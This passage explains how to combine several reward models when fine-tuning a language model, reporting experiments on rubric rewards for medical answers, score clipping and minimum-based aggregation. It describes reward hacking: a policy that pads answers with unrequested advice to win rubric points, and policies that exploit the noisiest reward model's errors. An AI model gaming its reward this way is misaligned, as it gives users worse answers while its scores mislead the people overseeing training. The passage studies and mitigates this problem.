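*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tests what happens when high scores can no longer make up for low ones. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to answer medical questions, using rewards from rubrics. An AI judge then scored its answers on coverage, using the kind of criteria used in training, and on appropriateness, using separate criteria written by physicians.

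| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum of the criteria | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Same criteria in groups, each all-or-nothing | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Rewritten groups with failure conditions | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| One rewritten group | 36.9 | 33.5 |
| One overall score for the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 |

The weighted sum led to clear overoptimization. Coverage rose, but appropriateness fell by more than half. The policy had learned to gain easy points by adding unrequested advice. When told only that a baby had a fever, it wrote about 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case. Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered about a third of the loss.

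The all-or-nothing rule was not essential. A version that gave partial credit for each group reached 36.3, and the overall score did as well as the rewritten groups. No version came close to the untrained model's appropriateness. The grouped rewards still add the groups together, so a policy can raise its reward by writing more.

### The costs of a low score

All-or-nothing rewards provide less training signal. If a response meets each of ten criteria with an independent probability of 80%, only 11% of responses meet all ten, and 40% of groups of eight responses include none that meet all ten. GRPO learns nothing from such groups because every response in them gets the same reward. In the medical experiment, about two thirds of the response groups had identical rewards when all the criteria were combined into one group. Taking the minimum has the same weakness when rewards are binary, and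 it did not reliably prevent a takeover in the experiments of Li and colleagues. *TRACE* (2026), a paper on training AI agents, recommends multiplying the components and adding a small weighted sum, so that partial successes still earn different rewards. The sum also allows high scores on some components to partly offset low scores on others again.

A wrongly low score does more damage when high scores on the other rewards cannot offset it. In the table of four responses, the minimum ranks the excellent but underrated response below the passable one. The risk grows with the number of rewards. If each of ten models independently has a 5% chance of scoring a good response far too low, about 40% of good responses receive at least one such score.

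Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, limit scores from below as well as above. Their method splits a judge's scores for each prompt into a low and a high cluster, then clips all of them to the range between the two clusters' medians. A fixed sigmoid can discard too much information. In one group of responses, it turned 23 of 24 scores into nearly 0 or 1. After GRPO training with this clipping, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model averaged 52.2 over three random seeds on WritingBench, a writing benchmark, compared with 48.5 for sigmoids, 45.8 for raw scores and 43.3 before training.

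The method suits judges whose scores form two clusters, but with learned rewards, one enormous score can form the high cluster by itself. For the four responses in the table, the algorithm would set the range from 0 to 20, and the exploit would still rank first.

### Pressure on the least reliable model

Any rule that gives more weight to the lowest-scoring reward may give more influence to the least accurate reward model. Suppose two models have normally distributed errors centred on zero, with standard deviations of 1 and 3. The noisier model's score is at least two points too low for 25% of responses, compared with 2.3% for the other. The lowest scores therefore come more often from the noisier model, and a policy can raise them by exploiting that model's errors.

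Fan and colleagues found a related problem when they rescaled every criterion to have the same average score gap between responses that met it and responses that didn't. The share of groups that a Mistral judge ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3%, even though the rescaling used the correct labels. The rescaling magnified the judge's errors on criteria where the judge barely distinguished good responses from bad ones.

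The reference determines how long the pressure to raise a reward lasts. In the example with 300,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 3,000 for safety, the safety model probably becomes unreliable first. If its reference lies beyond that point, the log-sigmoid keeps at least half its maximum slope while true safety declines. Helpfulness is already past its own reference, so it does little to offset this pressure. Setting a reference too high has the same effect as setting one of Moskovitz and colleagues' thresholds too high.

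Wang and colleagues recommend a reference that represents a good response, that the policy can reach, and at which the reward model still makes meaningful predictions. The references also serve as weights, since a reward with a lower reference flattens sooner and leaves more of the optimization pressure on the others. Doubling a reward's scores also makes it flatten twice as fast. Bradley–Terry training gives learned rewards a natural scale, but a formula that rewards brevity has none, so the developer has to choose one.

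A developer who uses these rules should find out which component most often scores lowest, and collect more comparisons or add ensemble members for that component first.
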